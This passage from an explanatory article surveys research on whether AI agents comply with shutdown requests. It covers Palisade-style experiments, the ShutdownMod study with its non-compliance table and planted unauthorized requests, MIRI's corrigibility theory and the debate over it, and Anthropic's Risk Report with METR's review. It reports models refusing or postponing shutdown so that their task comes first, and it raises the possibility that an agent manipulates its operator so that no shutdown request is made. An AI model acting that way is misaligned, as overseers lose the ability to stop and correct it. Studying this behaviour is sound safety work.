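Trying to hand in its answers early also counted as a failure, so the model did not necessarily sabotage shutdown in all of the 93% of runs outside the 7%. The two sets of clarified instructions, with and without the threat of replacement, also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

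Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to conflicting instructions, an explanation that doesn't require the models to want to survive. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well when the team tried them. A commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, even if an explicit instruction can override it. Designers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the investigators answered that the results fit a model that is only trying to finish its assigned task, and give no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

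Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and logged the agent's next response. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a program to check whether the request came from a trusted operator.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The main experiment had 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording. A smaller experiment used the first two sources, with no way to verify a request. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model didn't comply.

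| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
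| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Failure rates also varied with the wording and timing of the request. In the SWE-chat sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. On Terminal-Bench, its failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a recording to 2.9% near the end, while DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

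Some refusals without a check were reasonable, because the agent couldn't tell who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also planted 32 unauthorized shutdown requests in the files and query results that each agent read. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15, Fable for one and Qwen for none. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that a model also obeys unauthorized requests.

Being able to verify requests didn't remove the problem entirely. On SWE-chat, 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after the program had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reason the models gave most often there was that the task came first. In another 18.5% of these responses, though, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

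### What the tests leave open about the theorems

None of these tests measured ε. Researchers don't know what utility function the models maximize, if any, so they can't compare a refusal rate with a bound that depends on regret or model error.

The large changes in behaviour also don't establish a knife-edge in the theorems' sense, which concerns arbitrarily small errors. The tests changed one model's instructions, and even a perfect maximizer might act differently under different instructions. The results are still a practical reason for caution, because a model that complies under one wording may not comply under another.

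A model that complies in all 1,000 independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Four models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests, which would lower that upper bound to 0.1% if the tests were independent. But the tests reused 50 sessions and six requests, so they provide less evidence about new situations than 3,000 separate sessions would.

ShutdownMod also tests only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues point out. Much of the theory concerns agents that prevent requests in this way. Because the tests gave the models their tasks in the prompt, they don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

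Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each conversation was a test. The average was 0.79 for SWE-chat after the shutdown exchange, compared with 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. Real sessions in a separate reference collection averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests scored about as realistic as actual use. These estimates don't show what the tested models believed.

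### The dispute over exact models

MIRI argues that exact models expose difficulties that a real system's complications would hide. If AI systems had a natural design that let people correct them, MIRI would expect a simple version of it to work in a toy model. It sees no reason for real-world complications to make the problem easier. It also argues that tests can't replace theory, because people can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take control. Researchers therefore need a theory to predict how its behaviour will change as it becomes stronger.

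Critics in the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* object to MIRI's use of agents that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, conditions on preferences under which an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility. One commenter argues that these axioms don't describe people, companies or language models, partly because they ignore the time and resources that computation takes. A defender compares the axioms to Newton's theory of gravity, which is imperfect but useful. Another commenter replies that physicists know when Newton's theory is accurate, but that nobody has a comparable rule for the axioms.

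Another critic cites classical learning theory as an example of a theory that was misleading about neural networks. It measures a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, and bounds based on this measure suggested that very large networks would memorize their training data and fail on new examples, but in practice large networks often generalize well. This critic would take MIRI's conclusion more seriously if twenty papers each weakened its assumptions in a different way and showed which obstacles remained.

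That standard suits impossibility results as well as guarantees. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem meets it better than most because it covers optimal, noisy and random choices. The failures that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference depend more on how their agent calculates expected utility, so they are weaker evidence about networks that may not calculate it.

Some commenters give more weight to what models actually do. One argues that the theoretical problems with corrigibility "basically don't matter" for the behaviour of current language-model agents. The same commenter thinks MIRI counts resistance in experiments as support for its theory but dismisses the evidence when researchers find a simpler explanation. One reply is that capable models recognize artificial tests, so fixing their behaviour in a test may not change what they do in real situations.

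Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

Exact models are most useful here for choosing what to measure. For example, the coin-toss example in utility indifference suggests testing whether an agent tries to get itself shut down after bad luck, which few people would otherwise think to check. In the dispute with MIRI, Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, sees theoretical arguments both for nearly corrigible systems improving and for them getting worse. He thinks researchers basically have to test which effect is stronger. Even then, they would have to hope that a favourable result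 carried over to much more capable systems.

### What a current safety judgement rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a developer relies on when no theorem covers its models. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected. It supports the second claim with experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

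Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but they say it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

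Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities may become harder to support as models become more capable. A guarantee about behaviour under strong optimization would make the case for safety depend less on that claim, but only if developers could check that the guarantee's conditions hold for the more capable models.
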